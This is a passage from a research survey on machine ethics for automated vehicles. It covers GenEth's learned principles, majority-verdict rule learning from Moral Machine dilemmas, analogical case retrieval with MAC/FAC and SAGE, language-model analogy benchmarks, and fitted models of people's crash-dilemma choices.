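Either change resolves the tie, but neither settles many other cases. Suppose the car is moving more slowly and would bruise the person instead of killing them, with differentials of (−1, 2, −2, 0, −2) for taking control. Both versions of the lane clause still cover taking control, so the tie returns. If the ethicist had entered this milder swerve instead, GenEth would have had to raise the collision bound to 0 or the harm bound to −1, and either change would also settle the more dangerous swerve. The most useful case to add is therefore one in which the preferred action is only slightly better. Other conflicts would still need their own cases. For example, the principle does not yet settle whether to steer into a hay bale to spare a pedestrian, because the collision clause supports one action and the harm clause supports the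 other.

Giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the scores rarely produces a tie, but the Andersons reject this method because they had proved in their earlier medical work that such weights can't capture how duties interact. Fixed weights are enough for the six driving cases, however. Weights of 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2, in the order of the table, reproduce all six verdicts and also favour leaving the driver to swerve. But raising the weight on staying in the lane to 20 fits the six verdicts equally well, and the car would then take control and hit the person. GenEth's tie is better because an engineer can find it and add the missing case before the car is on the road.

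A designer could also supply some priorities from the start. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) proposes a system that combines background knowledge, including codes of conduct that provide general principles, with more detailed rules learned from cases. The background knowledge could sensibly include a rule that obeying lane markings never justifies hitting someone.

### Where the weather belongs

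GenEth has no feature for weather. It also leaves out time and probability, which Anderson and Anderson call "meta-features". These affect the scores without being ethical considerations in their own right, so the Andersons think both may belong in the software that works out the scores rather than in the principle.

Weather seems to belong there too. In case 6 a person is ahead and the driver has not begun to brake. With the speed, distance and reaction time of the earlier stopping-distance example, the car can prevent the collision by taking control on a dry road, but on a wet road it can only reduce the impact speed. The rain changes the scores for collision and harm, and when the car should act, but it doesn't change the principle. Even the courtesy of letting a drenched pedestrian cross first depends on the pedestrian's discomfort rather than on the rain itself.

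Under this arrangement, GenEth cannot make the mistake of learning that cars should give way when it rains, because rain is not in its vocabulary. The program avoids this mistake only because the ethicist has already decided that rain is not a feature and worked out how it affects the scores. GenEth's results therefore cannot show whether a system could make that distinction itself.

Dennis and Fisher found the same gap across the systems they reviewed. GenEth and the others rely on something else to turn the situation into a suitable logical or numerical form. In the published case studies, that step is either very simple or done for the system in advance. Dennis and Fisher also note that a single set of GenEth's features can mix a robot's readiness, which mostly means its battery charge, with something as abstract as "good". Each would need a different method to work out.

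Whole-number scores cause a further difficulty on a wet road. A five-point scale could easily give the same harm score to impacts at 26 and 34 km/h, the speeds that the two wet-road friction values produced. Probability is even harder to represent in whole numbers. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* describes an earlier utilitarian program, Jeremy, which multiplied each estimate of pleasure or displeasure by its likelihood, using 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. If GenEth did the same, a one-in-five chance of killing someone, a severe violation of −2, would score −0.4, which rounds to zero, the score for no harm.

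### Learning from the public's verdicts

The Andersons originally kept to cases where ethicists agree. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they argue that it is unfair to dismiss machine ethics because some extreme dilemmas have no agreed answer, and that not all ethical dilemmas involve life or death. A year later, however, they worked with Awad and colleagues on a method for life-and-death dilemmas. The group proposed that experts choose the conflicting features and build short scenarios from them, that members of the public judge the scenarios, and that inductive logic programming turn the majority verdicts into a principle. They see the public as a tie-breaker when experts cannot agree.

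They demonstrated this on 16 dilemmas from the Moral Machine survey, with about 15,500 responses. In each dilemma the car must kill either one person or two, and one side is crossing legally while the other is not. The groups also differ in gender, and half of the dilemmas include children. The majority spared the people who were crossing legally in all 16, and the researchers sum up the policy as sparing the legal over the illegal. The program produced this principle, in which an action is preferable if it meets either line:

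- Δfemale ≥ −3, Δlegal ≥ −2 and Δyoung ≥ −1
- Δmale ≥ 2, Δlegal ≥ −2 and Δyoung ≥ −1

Each differential compares how many people of that kind the two actions spare. Because every dilemma sets one person against two, the legality differential is always 3 for the majority's choice and −3 for the alternative. The condition Δlegal ≥ −2 alone therefore separates the two actions in all 16 dilemmas. The conditions on gender and age are unnecessary, and a policymaker reading the principle could wrongly conclude that the public cared about them.

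The principle also fails on a simple new case. Suppose the car must hit one of two men, only one of whom is crossing legally. The legality differential is 2 for sparing that man and −2 for sparing the other. Both values meet the bound of −2, so the principle ranks the two actions equally. A reader of the 16 verdicts would expect the public to spare the man crossing legally, but the program had only compared one person with two.

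Awad and colleagues also describe the opposite method, which starts with the strictest possible clause and loosens it just enough to cover the positive cases. This should state the policy more clearly. For the public's verdicts, it yields a clause with Δlegal ≥ 3, which is clearer but still does not cover the two men. The worked example in the April 2020 preprint gives Δlegal ≥ −3 instead, because it uses the verdicts of an invented practice policy for four of the dilemmas with children. All 16 dilemmas meet that bound whichever side the car spares, so the bound does not make the decision depend on legality.

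The researchers acknowledge limits to the proposal. The respondents were mostly men in their twenties and thirties who had been to college, and the researchers recommend a nationally representative sample for real use. They also accept that the experts' choice of features can be debatable and biased. Even a perfectly representative sample would not make the majority's verdict right, and many people would object to a policy that chooses who will be killed based on who is crossing illegally.

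In *Towards Moral Machines*, Susan Anderson accepts a role for the public here because driverless cars would probably cause fewer deaths than human drivers, and people may be more willing to allow them if they have had a say in what the cars do in a fatal emergency. This is a fair argument for consulting the public, but people can only judge the scenarios that experts give them. If every scenario includes a pedestrian's age, gender and legal position but never whether the person wants to cross, no number of responses will show that this matters.

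## An experiment on cases that look alike but differ morally

GenEth turns its cases into a principle and then no longer needs them. A system can instead keep its cases and give each new problem the verdict of the most similar case. This is closer to what a casuist does, but it goes wrong if the system picks a case that only looks similar. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, tested whether a system makes this mistake less often after merging similar cases into generalisations.

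### Two ways to stop a bomb

A bomb in a restaurant is about to kill nine guests. In one version, someone can throw the bomb onto the patio, where it will kill one guest. In the other, someone can throw one guest onto the bomb, which will kill that guest but save the nine. The place, the weapon and the numbers are the same, but people tend to accept throwing the bomb and reject throwing the guest.

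A common explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas. On a popular reading, it permits harm that is a foreseen side effect of preventing a greater harm, but forbids harm used as the means of preventing the greater one. The harm from throwing the bomb onto the patio is a side effect, because the throw would work just as well if the patio were empty. Throwing the guest uses harm as the means, because it works only if the guest takes the blast.

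The story comes from *Throwing a Bomb on a Person* by the psychologists Waldmann and Dieterich (2007), who wrote four pairs of this kind, about a train, a bomb, a virus and a torpedo. In the train pair, a train is heading for a bus with ten passengers. In one version, an employee can redirect the train towards a bus with two passengers. In the other, the employee can push that bus into the train's path. Fifty-six students rated the proposed actions from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely yes), each seeing only one version of each story. In all four pairs, the students tended to recommend redirecting the threat and advise against moving the victims.

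### What comes to mind

Someone who knows only one of the bomb stories will probably think of it on hearing the other, and may then copy the wrong verdict. Gentner (1987), in *Mechanisms of Analogical Learning*, reports that surface similarity affects which cases people recall more than it affects the inferences they draw once they have an analogy. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, studied recall and inference separately. As Blass and Forbus summarise the research, surface similarity makes people more likely to recall a case, while structural similarity best predicts whether they will draw an inference from it.

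People sometimes think of a structurally similar case without help, but *Reviving inert knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) suggests that similar characters and settings prompt most remindings. Many of these are harmless. Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994) give the example of a bicycle that reminds someone of another bicycle, and a driver who sees a cyclist has good reason to think of other cyclists. Such remindings cause trouble when cases look alike but differ in structure, as with the person waiting for a bus beside a crosswalk. Experts seem less easily misled. Blass and Forbus cite a 1988 study by Novick in which experts did not show the usual bias towards surface matches.

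### Matching by structure

Gentner's structure-mapping theory treats an analogy as an alignment between the relations in two situations. The Structure Mapping Engine (SME), a program based on this theory, takes two descriptions in formal logic and pairs up the things that play the same role in each. It ranks alignments higher if they preserve relations between relations, such as one event causing another. If the known case contains a fact with no counterpart in the new one, SME proposes the counterpart as a *candidate inference*.

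Suppose a precedent records that a pedestrian is about to cross the car's path, that a collision would injure the pedestrian, and that the car should therefore give way. In the night-time scene, SME would pair the cyclist with the pedestrian because both have the same relation to the car, and then propose that the car give way to the cyclist. SME also distinguishes a car that drives at a cyclist from a cyclist who swerves into a car. Kim and colleagues doubted that a purely associative system could handle this kind of difference in roles.

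Running SME on every case in a large memory would take too long, so a program called MAC/FAC (short for "many are called, few are chosen") works in two stages. The first stage reduces each description to a list of numbers that records its contents but not how they are connected. The table gives simplified, made-up lists for three of the dilemmas.

| | Throw the bomb onto the patio | Throw a guest onto the bomb | Redirect the train |
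|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Throwing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Groups of guests | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Train | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Redirecting | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Buses | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Possible harms | 2 | 2 | 2 |

To compare two cases, MAC/FAC multiplies their numbers row by row and adds the results, which gives the dot product

**a** · **b** = Σ *aᵢbᵢ*

The two bomb cases score 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10. The patio case and the train case score only 4, although they have the same verdict. The program passes up to three of the best-scoring cases to the second stage, where SME compares them with the new case in full. A precedent with the right structure does not reach this stage if it looks too different from the new case.

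### Merging cases into generalisations

The Sequential Analogical Generalization Engine, or SAGE, tries to reduce this bias by merging cases. When a new case arrives, SAGE uses MAC/FAC to find the most similar one in its library. If the match is close enough, it merges the two and replaces things that differ, such as a bomb and a train, with an abstract placeholder. Each fact then receives a probability equal to the share of the merged cases that contain it:

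*P*(fact) = cases containing the fact / cases merged

Later comparisons ignore any fact whose probability is below a fixed cutoff. Suppose SAGE merges three dilemmas, one about a train, one about a virus and one about a torpedo, and the harm in each is a side effect. Details specific to one setting have a probability of 1/3, while the fact that nobody is used as a means has a probability of 1. A cutoff above 1/3 therefore removes those details and keeps the structure that the dilemmas share.

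However, SAGE can keep an irrelevant fact because it is frequent. If it merged the twenty rainy precedents, it would drop a red coat that appeared once but keep rain at a probability of 1, the same as the pedestrian about to cross. It can also drop a relevant fact that is rare. If it merged all 100 precedents from the earlier example, including the five in which the person was waiting for a bus, "waiting for a bus" would have a probability of 0.05 and would probably fall below the cutoff, although it reverses the verdict. The method works well when irrelevant details vary from case to case and relevant ones stay the same. Waldmann and Dieterich's dilemmas are like this because they repeat one contrast in four settings.

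### Eight dilemmas and four methods

Blass and Forbus extended MoralDM, a program that Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) designed to combine explicit moral rules with analogies to solved cases. One rule covers protected values, which people refuse to trade off whatever the benefit. The original program compared each new problem with every case it knew. Its analogies alone gave the majority's answer in three of four scenarios from Waldmann and Dieterich, and its rules did so in all four.

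For the new experiment, Blass and Forbus used all eight dilemmas, two from each pair. They left out MoralDM's other dilemmas because the right answer to those was always to do nothing, so a system could have done well on them by chance. Each of the eight has three matching cases among the other seven, which share its moral structure but have a different setting. The remaining four are confounds, which have the opposite verdict, and one of them is the dilemma's lookalike.

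The researchers tested each dilemma with every possible training set drawn from the other seven. That makes 127 non-empty sets per dilemma, or 1,016 trials for each of four methods:

- exhaustive comparison, which runs SME on every training case
- MAC/FAC on single cases
- MAC/FAC on SAGE's generalisations
- MAC/FAC on single cases and generalisations together

### What the generalisations added

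Across all the trials, generalisations gave the same results as exhaustive comparison, which Blass and Forbus treat as the best possible performance. With one to four training cases, the choice of retrieval method made no significant difference. With five to seven, generalisations did better than both single cases and the combined library. When all seven other cases were available, single cases solved six of the eight dilemmas, and every other method solved all eight.

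Accuracy also rose with the number of training cases. Much of that rise occurred because larger training sets are more likely to contain a matching case, and every method needs at least one to answer. A matching case is present in 43% of training sets of size one, 71% of size two, 89% of size three, 97% of size four and all larger sets. The trials with five to seven training cases are therefore the better test of whether a method can find a matching case.

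Accuracy with single cases reached nearly 100% with four training cases, then fell to 75% with seven. Blass and Forbus explain the fall in their supplementary material. The system retrieves at most three cases and, if none of them works, tries once more without them. With a library of four, these two attempts usually cover every case. With seven, up to four confounds can rank above a good match, and the system may stop before reaching it. Generalisations avoid this because merging cases removes many of the details that make a confound look like a good match.

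Single cases and the combined library both became less accurate as confounds were added, although the correlation was weak (*r* = −0.11). For generalisations the decline was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08), though a small decline remains possible. The evidence is limited because the 232 trials with five to seven training cases reuse the same eight dilemmas, and with the full library the advantage over single cases comes from two of them.

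Blass and Forbus expect the accuracy of single cases to rise steadily as the library grows. That seems right only if good matches also become easier to retrieve. In a library with thousands of rainy crosswalk cases and one bus stop case, a system that looks at six cases could easily miss the bus stop.

### How much the system already knew

Before making any comparison, the system used hand-written rules to work out whether each choice violated a protected value, how many people it affected, whether it was an action or an omission, and whether the harm was a means or a side effect. Blass and Forbus hope that a later system will learn these facts by analogy too.

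The training cases contained reasons as well as verdicts. In the patio case, the added facts included that throwing the bomb is right because it prevents a worse outcome and the harm is not the means of preventing it. Blass and Forbus defend this by pointing out that parents who tell a child a moral story also explain why the right choice is right. This is a fair way to teach, and Horty's reason model likewise attaches a reason to each precedent. But including the reasons weakens their claim that the system followed the doctrine of double effect without being given it explicitly. Nobody wrote the doctrine down as a general rule, but every training case included the main part of it with the verdict.

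The result also depended heavily on a consistency check. If the system retrieves the thrown-guest case as a precedent for the patio case, SME proposes that the harm on the patio is also a means. The description of the patio case already rules that out, so the system rejects the precedent and tries another. As a result, it could give the right answer or no answer, but never a wrong one. Its accuracy score therefore measures how often it found a usable precedent before giving up.

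So the check stopped the system from confusing the two bombs, while the generalisations helped it find a better precedent. On the road, the check would work only if the description of the scene included the deciding fact. If the description left out that the pedestrian was waiting for a bus, the check would find no contradiction and the car would stop.

### Whether the means explains the verdicts

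Another limitation of the eight dilemmas comes from the original psychology research. Waldmann and Dieterich ran a second experiment to test whether people really object to using the victims as a means. They gave each of 123 students one of three versions of the train story. In the new version, a side track looped back to the main line, so the train would have gone on to hit the ten passengers if the bus carrying two passengers had not been there to stop it. The two were therefore a means of saving the ten, even though the employee moved only the train.

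| What the employee does | Harm to the two passengers | Mean rating (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Redirects the train | Side effect | 4.85 |
| Redirects the train onto the loop | Means | 4.74 |
| Pushes the bus into the train's path | Means | 3.73 |

The first two ratings did not differ significantly, but both were significantly higher than the third. Waldmann and Dieterich conclude that the students' judgments depended on what the action moved. Redirecting a train draws attention to how many people it will hit on each track, whereas pushing a bus draws attention to the two people inside, who would otherwise have been safe, and away from the ten others. A similar study by Hauser, Young and Cushman found an intermediate rating for the loop, which Waldmann and Dieterich attribute to instructions that compared the victim to a heavy object.

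In the dilemmas that Blass and Forbus used, the two explanations always give the same verdict, because whenever the harm is a means, the action also moves the victims. The system could therefore reproduce every verdict using double effect, even if the students had been responding to something else. Adding the loop would distinguish between the two explanations. The system would record the harm as a means and probably match the loop with cases where acting is wrong, but the students favoured acting. Blass and Forbus acknowledge criticism of the doctrine but use it as the simplest account of the results they simulate.

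Some of the verdicts are also less reliable than they look. Students in the first experiment advised against pushing the bus, but the same story received an average rating of 3.73 in the second, slightly above the midpoint of 3.5. Waldmann and Dieterich also report that people in pilot research who saw both versions of a dilemma carried their verdict over from one to the other. The resemblance may have misled them, or comparing the versions may have convinced them that the difference was unimportant. Researchers who collect verdicts on matched road scenes should therefore show some reviewers one scene and others both, then compare the answers.

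In the experiment, Blass and Forbus treat the majority's verdict as correct, but they want future machines to follow their owners' morals. In their supplementary material, they imagine a child running in front of a car that can avoid the child only by going over a cliff. They think the passenger's values should decide what the car does. But the child has not agreed to those values and cannot know what they are.

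*Interactive Learning and Analogical Chaining for Moral and Commonsense Reasoning* (Blass, 2016), a later research plan, proposes to learn one person's norms by asking which of several similar stories illustrate the same principle. The other stories would be near-misses that show where the principle stops applying. This could correct SAGE's main weakness, since a near-miss draws attention to a rare fact that changes the verdict.

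### Whether language models match stories by structure

MoralDM needs descriptions in formal logic, while a language model can read a story as written. Several recent tests measure whether language models match stories by structure. The models choose the most similar story rather than give a moral verdict, so the results are evidence about finding a precedent, not about whether the precedent's verdict is right.

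*Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 problems from the 1993 study by Gentner and colleagues. In one, a teacher burns down her principal's office because he refused her a raise. The model has to choose between two stories about a sailor who attacks his captain's cabin with dynamite. In the correct one, he attacks because the captain refused him leave. In the other, he attacks out of impatience, and the captain refuses him leave afterwards. The two stories have nearly the same people and events, so the model has to choose between them by their causal order.

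People and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters both chose correctly 85% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 82% of the time. But a much simpler method, which compared overall representations of the texts from the older model BERT, got 78%, which shows that a fairly high score is possible without following the causes step by step. The problems had also been in print for decades, so the models may have seen them in training.

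Small models do much worse when the right story looks different from the original. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with eight billion parameters on stories that illustrate proverbs. A "near" analogy shares surface features with the original story, and a "far" one does not. The models chose between two stories, so guessing would score 50%.

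| Method | Near analogies | Far analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, direct answer | 52% | 52% |
| Qwen3, step-by-step reasoning | 79% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1, direct answer | 76% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1, step-by-step reasoning | 75% | 41% |
| Structure mapping on Qwen3's event phrases | 67% | 24% |
| The same, with more abstract phrases | 67% | 46% |

Step-by-step reasoning made Qwen3 better at near analogies and worse at far ones. Structure mapping did worst of all when given phrases taken directly from the stories, because it compared them by how similar their wording was. Replacing each event with a more abstract description, such as "tasks workload" for "Johnny had too many projects", nearly doubled the score on far analogies. So structure mapping also needs descriptions at the right level of abstraction. In the experiment by Blass and Forbus, hand-written rules supplied these.

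Larger models handle these stories much better. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) drew on the same collection and asked models to score 20 candidates, including wrong ones that shared surface features with the original. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, ranked a matching story above a non-matching one in 89% of comparisons. Two small Llama models did so in 49% and 45%, no better than chance. The overall figures do not show how many of the larger models' mistakes came from wrong candidates with shared surface features.

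*The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) found that models were more likely to solve story analogies when their internal representations of the two stories were more closely aligned, even when the stories shared few words. In its wider tests, models often encoded the right relation but failed to apply it to the new case.

For some stories, the right match is unclear even to people. Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026) ran a competition, *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, in which systems judged which of two stories was more like a third in theme, course of action and outcome. They kept only items on which two commercial language models disagreed. Two human annotators agreed on only about two thirds of the items. The best system scored 78%, about level with a single annotator, while a method that counted shared words scored 56%.

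*Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025) compared GPT-4, now an old model, with 199 people. Each had to solve two business problems and say which of two source stories had helped. GPT-4 almost never missed a relevant analogy but often applied a wrong one because of surface features, while people often missed the right one but seldom applied a wrong one. Puranam and colleagues suggest having models propose analogies and people screen them. For a car, reviewers would have to screen in advance, by checking which precedents the system retrieves for scenes that look familiar but need a different verdict.

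## Human judgements about driving and the models fitted to them

A system that learns from people's verdicts inherits their inconsistencies. If people give traffic law a lot of weight in one kind of scene and little in another, a system trained on the first kind will misjudge the second, however well it has learned from its precedents. So it matters whether people's priorities stay the same across road situations. Most of the evidence comes from life-and-death dilemmas, but some newer studies cover ordinary traffic.

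### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine website shows a car whose brakes have failed. Visitors choose which of two groups it should spare, and each session has 13 such scenes. The site builds the groups from twenty types of character, such as a pregnant woman, a female doctor, a criminal or a dog. It also varies who is in the car, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally and whether the car has to swerve to spare them. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who published the main results in 2018, collected about forty million decisions from more than two hundred countries. According to *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, the strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing people over animals, sparing more lives over fewer, and sparing the young.

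The strength of these preferences varied by country. Awad's team sorted countries into three clusters by their pattern of answers. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster that included many Asian countries, and the preference for sparing people over pets was weaker in a cluster made up largely of Latin American countries. Suryana and colleagues think such variation shows how hard it would be to develop one framework for all automated vehicles. A priority learned from one country's verdicts may not hold in another, even for identical scenes.

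Critics object to the survey's game-like setting as well as raising the usual objections to trolley cases, as Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues note in *Goodness behind a wheel* (2026). Another objection is that the features include individual characteristics, which *How does the method change what we measure?* reports that an ethics commission of the German transport ministry ruled out considering in such dilemmas. A model could therefore predict the public's choices perfectly while relying on features that a regulator would forbid.

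### A shared formula

Researchers have fitted several models to these decisions. Three of the best known start from the same idea, which is to score each group and compare the scores:

*P*(spare A rather than B) = *F*(**w** · (**a** − **b**))

Here **a** and **b** list the features of the two groups, **w** gives each feature a weight, and *F* is an S-shaped function that turns the difference in scores into a probability. *F* is often the logistic function, *F*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

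In an invented example, a model gives a weight of 0.8 to a girl, 0.3 to an old man and −0.4 to crossing illegally. If both pedestrians are crossing legally, the girl's score is 0.5 higher, and the model predicts that 62% of people will spare her. If only she is crossing illegally, the difference falls to 0.1 and the prediction to 52%.

The formula assumes that people's priorities stay the same across situations, at least within the survey, so each weight is the same in every dilemma. For example, the penalty for crossing illegally is 0.4 whether a child or an adult does it, and whether a person or a cat is on the other side of the dilemma.

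### Individuals who borrow from their group

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, gave each respondent a separate set of weights. (This is a different Kim from the one who defended the generalisation principle.) They first translated the characters into 18 more abstract features, so that a female doctor counts as female and as a doctor. Thirteen answers are too few to estimate 18 weights reliably, so the model also uses what it knows about similar people:

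**w**ᵢ ~ Normal(**w**_g, **Σ**_g)

Person *i*'s weights come from a distribution centred on **w**_g, the average weights of a group of people, such as the residents of one country. These groups are unrelated to the scenario groups. The matrix **Σ**_g describes how much the weights differ between members of the group and which weights tend to vary together. For someone who has never judged a scene with a pregnant woman, the model starts from the group's average weight for pregnancy and adjusts it if that person gives unusual weight to infants, because the two weights are likely to be related.

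To test the model, Kim and colleagues took the first 13 answers of 10,000 respondents. They drew samples of 4 to 128 people, trained the model on eight answers from each person and predicted the other five. Accuracy, which they report only in a plot, rose as the sample grew, whereas a version that treated each respondent in isolation did not improve. In a sample of 1,727 Americans, respondents also took longer over dilemmas that the model rated close to even. Anyone collecting verdicts on road scenes could therefore record response times as an easily collected sign of which precedents are uncertain.

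The model has no interactions between features, so a weight cannot depend on what else is in the scene, although **Σ**_g can capture that people who value infants also value pregnant women. The method could answer the question about transfer directly if a researcher grouped the data by scenario instead of by respondent. Each group of scenes, such as rainy crosswalks or night-time junctions, would then have its own weights, and **Σ**_g would measure how far people's priorities shift between groups. Kim and colleagues did not try this. They inferred and tested their weights on data from the same source, and suggest testing them next on dilemmas from other contexts.

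### A vote among 1.3 million models

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, wanted a car to consult the public's preferences in a split second, but only when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle it. They described each option by 22 features plus the total number of characters, and fitted separate weights for each of 1.3 million people. Their *F* is the cumulative normal distribution, Φ. They then averaged the weights into a single set, **w̄**, and the car picks the option **x** with the highest **w̄** · **x**. They prove that in the averaged model this option wins or ties for first under any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support.

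The proof applies to the averaged model, which can give a different result from a vote among the individuals. Suppose two voters score option A one point above B, and a third scores B three points above A. Each of the first two would choose A with probability Φ(1), or 84%, and the third almost never would. A therefore gets 56% of the expected vote. But B's average score is a third of a point higher, so the car would choose B.

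Noothigattu and colleagues tested how often the averaged model picks the same winner as a simulated vote among the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of tests with two options and 95.1% with ten, so reversals like the one above seem to be rare in these data. Because the tests compare models only with each other, these percentages don't measure how accurately either method predicts human choices.

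The individual models are also unreliable. Respondents made about 14 comparisons each, fewer than the 23 weights, so many different sets of weights would fit one person's answers. In a simulation with invented voters and only ten features, 30 comparisons per voter reproduced the right collective choice 84.3% of the time. Such models are more accurate when people answer more questions about something they know well. In a related project on distributing donated food, many participants answered up to 100 comparisons, and the fitted models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy.

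### What the simple formula missed

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, tested whether constant weights are enough. They kept the roughly 12.5 million decisions about dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their choice model has a weight for each of the twenty character types and two penalties, one if sparing a group requires the car to swerve and one if the group is crossing illegally. They also trained a neural network on 42 inputs that fully describe each dilemma. The network could combine these inputs in any way, so wherever it predicted people's decisions better, the choice model was probably missing something.

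One such case has a pregnant woman crossing illegally in front of the car and a cat crossing legally on the other side. In the survey, 78% of respondents spared the woman. The choice model predicted 41%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference between a woman and a cat. The network predicted 80%. The penalties worked well enough when both sides were people, but not when one side was people and the other was animals. Respondents also paid less attention to who was crossing legally when age was the main difference between the two sides.

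*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), a follow-up by the same researchers, used about 15.2 million decisions. They kept adding terms to the choice model until it matched the network. The table gives accuracy on the held-out 20% of the data.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Character weights only | 71.9% |
| Both | 75.6% |
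| Adding six contrasts, such as people against animals | 76.0% |
| Adding finer contrasts, such as doctors against others | 76.4% |
| Adding interactions of two and three features | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Predicting each dilemma's actual split of answers | 80.4% |

The last row shows roughly the best any model could do, since people disagree about the same dilemma. It slightly overstates how well a model could do, because the researchers calculated it from the same answers that it predicts.

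Together, the added terms raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, but without them the model got the majority's verdict wrong in whole classes of dilemma. A designer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily decide that the terms were not worth adding.

Agrawal and colleagues then ran new experiments on three of the patterns they had found. One pattern was an exception to the rule about animals. When participants chose between a dog and a person, they spared criminals 11 to 28% less often than they spared a homeless man, an old man or another adult man.

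Another pattern concerned children. The formula gives the same prediction for a choice between an old woman and a girl whether the two are alone or each accompanied by an adult woman, because the extra woman appears on both sides and cancels out. People treated the two choices alike when the girl was crossing legally, but when she was crossing illegally, they were harsher on her side if the adult was there. The researchers suggest that people excuse a child who does not know better but not the adult next to her. In the new experiment, three of the four differences they had predicted were significant, and so was one of the eight they had expected to be non-significant.

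The last pattern appeared when there was no crossing signal, so nobody could tell whether the pedestrian was crossing legally. People treated a woman or an athlete in the car's path as halfway between a legal and an illegal crosser, but treated a man or a large person almost as if they were crossing illegally. All eight predictions about this pattern held up. The researchers conjecture that people assume fault to justify the choice they already favour.

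The treatment of the child looks like a real moral distinction that a good system should learn, but the treatment of the large person looks like prejudice. Noothigattu and colleagues hope that averaging will cancel much of the noise from careless answers. It should cancel random errors, but a bias that most respondents share will remain however many of them vote.

### Odd verdicts and new dilemmas

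In the follow-up, the choice model was furthest from the data in a dilemma where 99.4% of 649 respondents chose to kill four people rather than a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11 to 26% chose to kill the people. The researchers attribute the result to noise and trust the network, which had predicted 17%. They are probably right to distrust the figure, but chance could hardly produce it from 649 independent answers, so a fault in the data seems more likely. Dismissing odd verdicts as noise would be risky with the bus-stop precedents, where the odd verdicts were correct. A reviewer has to look at the scene before deciding whether an odd verdict is an error.

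The accuracy figures are also weaker evidence of transfer than they seem. Some dilemmas had more than 2,500 respondents, so if Agrawal and colleagues split the data at random, answers to the same dilemma would have ended up in both the training and the test data. Even a dilemma that was new to the model would have come from the same website and involved the same twenty characters, failed brakes and certain deaths, whereas the night-time cyclist is a different kind of case.

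Researchers could run a harder test on the existing data by training on every dilemma between groups of people and holding out those between people and animals. The simple choice model would probably do badly, because it misjudged many of those dilemmas even after training on them. The dilemmas between passengers and pedestrians, which Agrawal and colleagues set aside, would make another good held-out group.

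### Everyday scenes

The experts in the study by Suryana and colleagues judged a car stuck behind a slow cyclist. The study builds on meaningful human control, which requires an automated system to respond to the human reasons that would justify its actions. These include moral reasons such as fairness, strategic ones such as travel time, tactical ones about dealing with other road users, and operational ones about braking and steering. All 13 kinds of reason had come up by the 14th of the 18 interviews, which suggests that more interviews of the same type would have added little.

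The 2026 journal version derives an order of priority from the experts' answers. The safety of vulnerable road users comes first. Wider safety and traffic rules are important but conditional, and other values, such as efficiency, count only when safety is not compromised. This order would justify crossing the double line for the cyclist. Taken literally, it has the problem that Ross found in any fixed ranking of duties. Overtaking a cyclist always adds a little risk, so a car that put the cyclist's safety above everything else would never overtake. The experts presumably had some acceptable level of risk in mind, and a designer would need to find out what it was. The order also rests on one scene and on experts from mostly Western countries. The researchers present it as grounded in that scene, so it is unclear whether it holds at a foggy crosswalk.

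*Development and classification of autonomous vehicle's ambiguous driving scenario* (2024) covers more situations. After interviews with industry experts, its authors wrote 28 ambiguous scenarios and asked 548 users of automated vehicles about the moral, ethical, legal, practical and safety aspects of each. Safety came out highest in all 28. The study then used the answers to classify the scenarios:

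- "moral" where the car yields to others
- "ethical" at bottlenecks
- "legal" where vehicles cross over
- "utility-related" where vehicles come to a halt

The difference between "moral" and "ethical" is hard to see, and the labels describe what a scene seems to be about rather than what the car should do in it. Still, these groups are more promising for collecting precedents than crash categories, because they follow the type of conflict between road users. If people think mainly about the law in one group and about courtesy in another, they may well give a traffic rule different weight in each. A researcher could check this by learning the weight from cross-over scenes and testing it on scenes where the car has to yield.

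### The same scene in words and on video

The most recent evidence on ordinary traffic comes from Cecchini and colleagues, who varied whether a human driver was a good or bad person, obeyed a traffic rule, and had a minor collision. In one scene, a parent rushing a child to school reaches a yellow light. The parent is either caring or abusive, stops or speeds up to beat the red light, and gets the child to school on time or has a small accident.

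In the first study, professional ethicists rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was on a scale from 1 to 10. About half read the scenes, and the others watched them as computer-generated video. In the second study, 146 students watched five scenes on a 360-degree screen. The table gives the change in the average rating, using the students' personal ratings rather than their judgements of what society would find acceptable.

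| Change in the scene | Ethicists, text | Ethicists, video | Students, 360-degree video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good driver instead of bad | +1.06 | +3.72 | +3.27 |
| Obeys the rule instead of breaking it | −1.37 | +1.66 | +0.88 |
| No collision instead of a collision | +1.97 | +0.13 | +0.73 |

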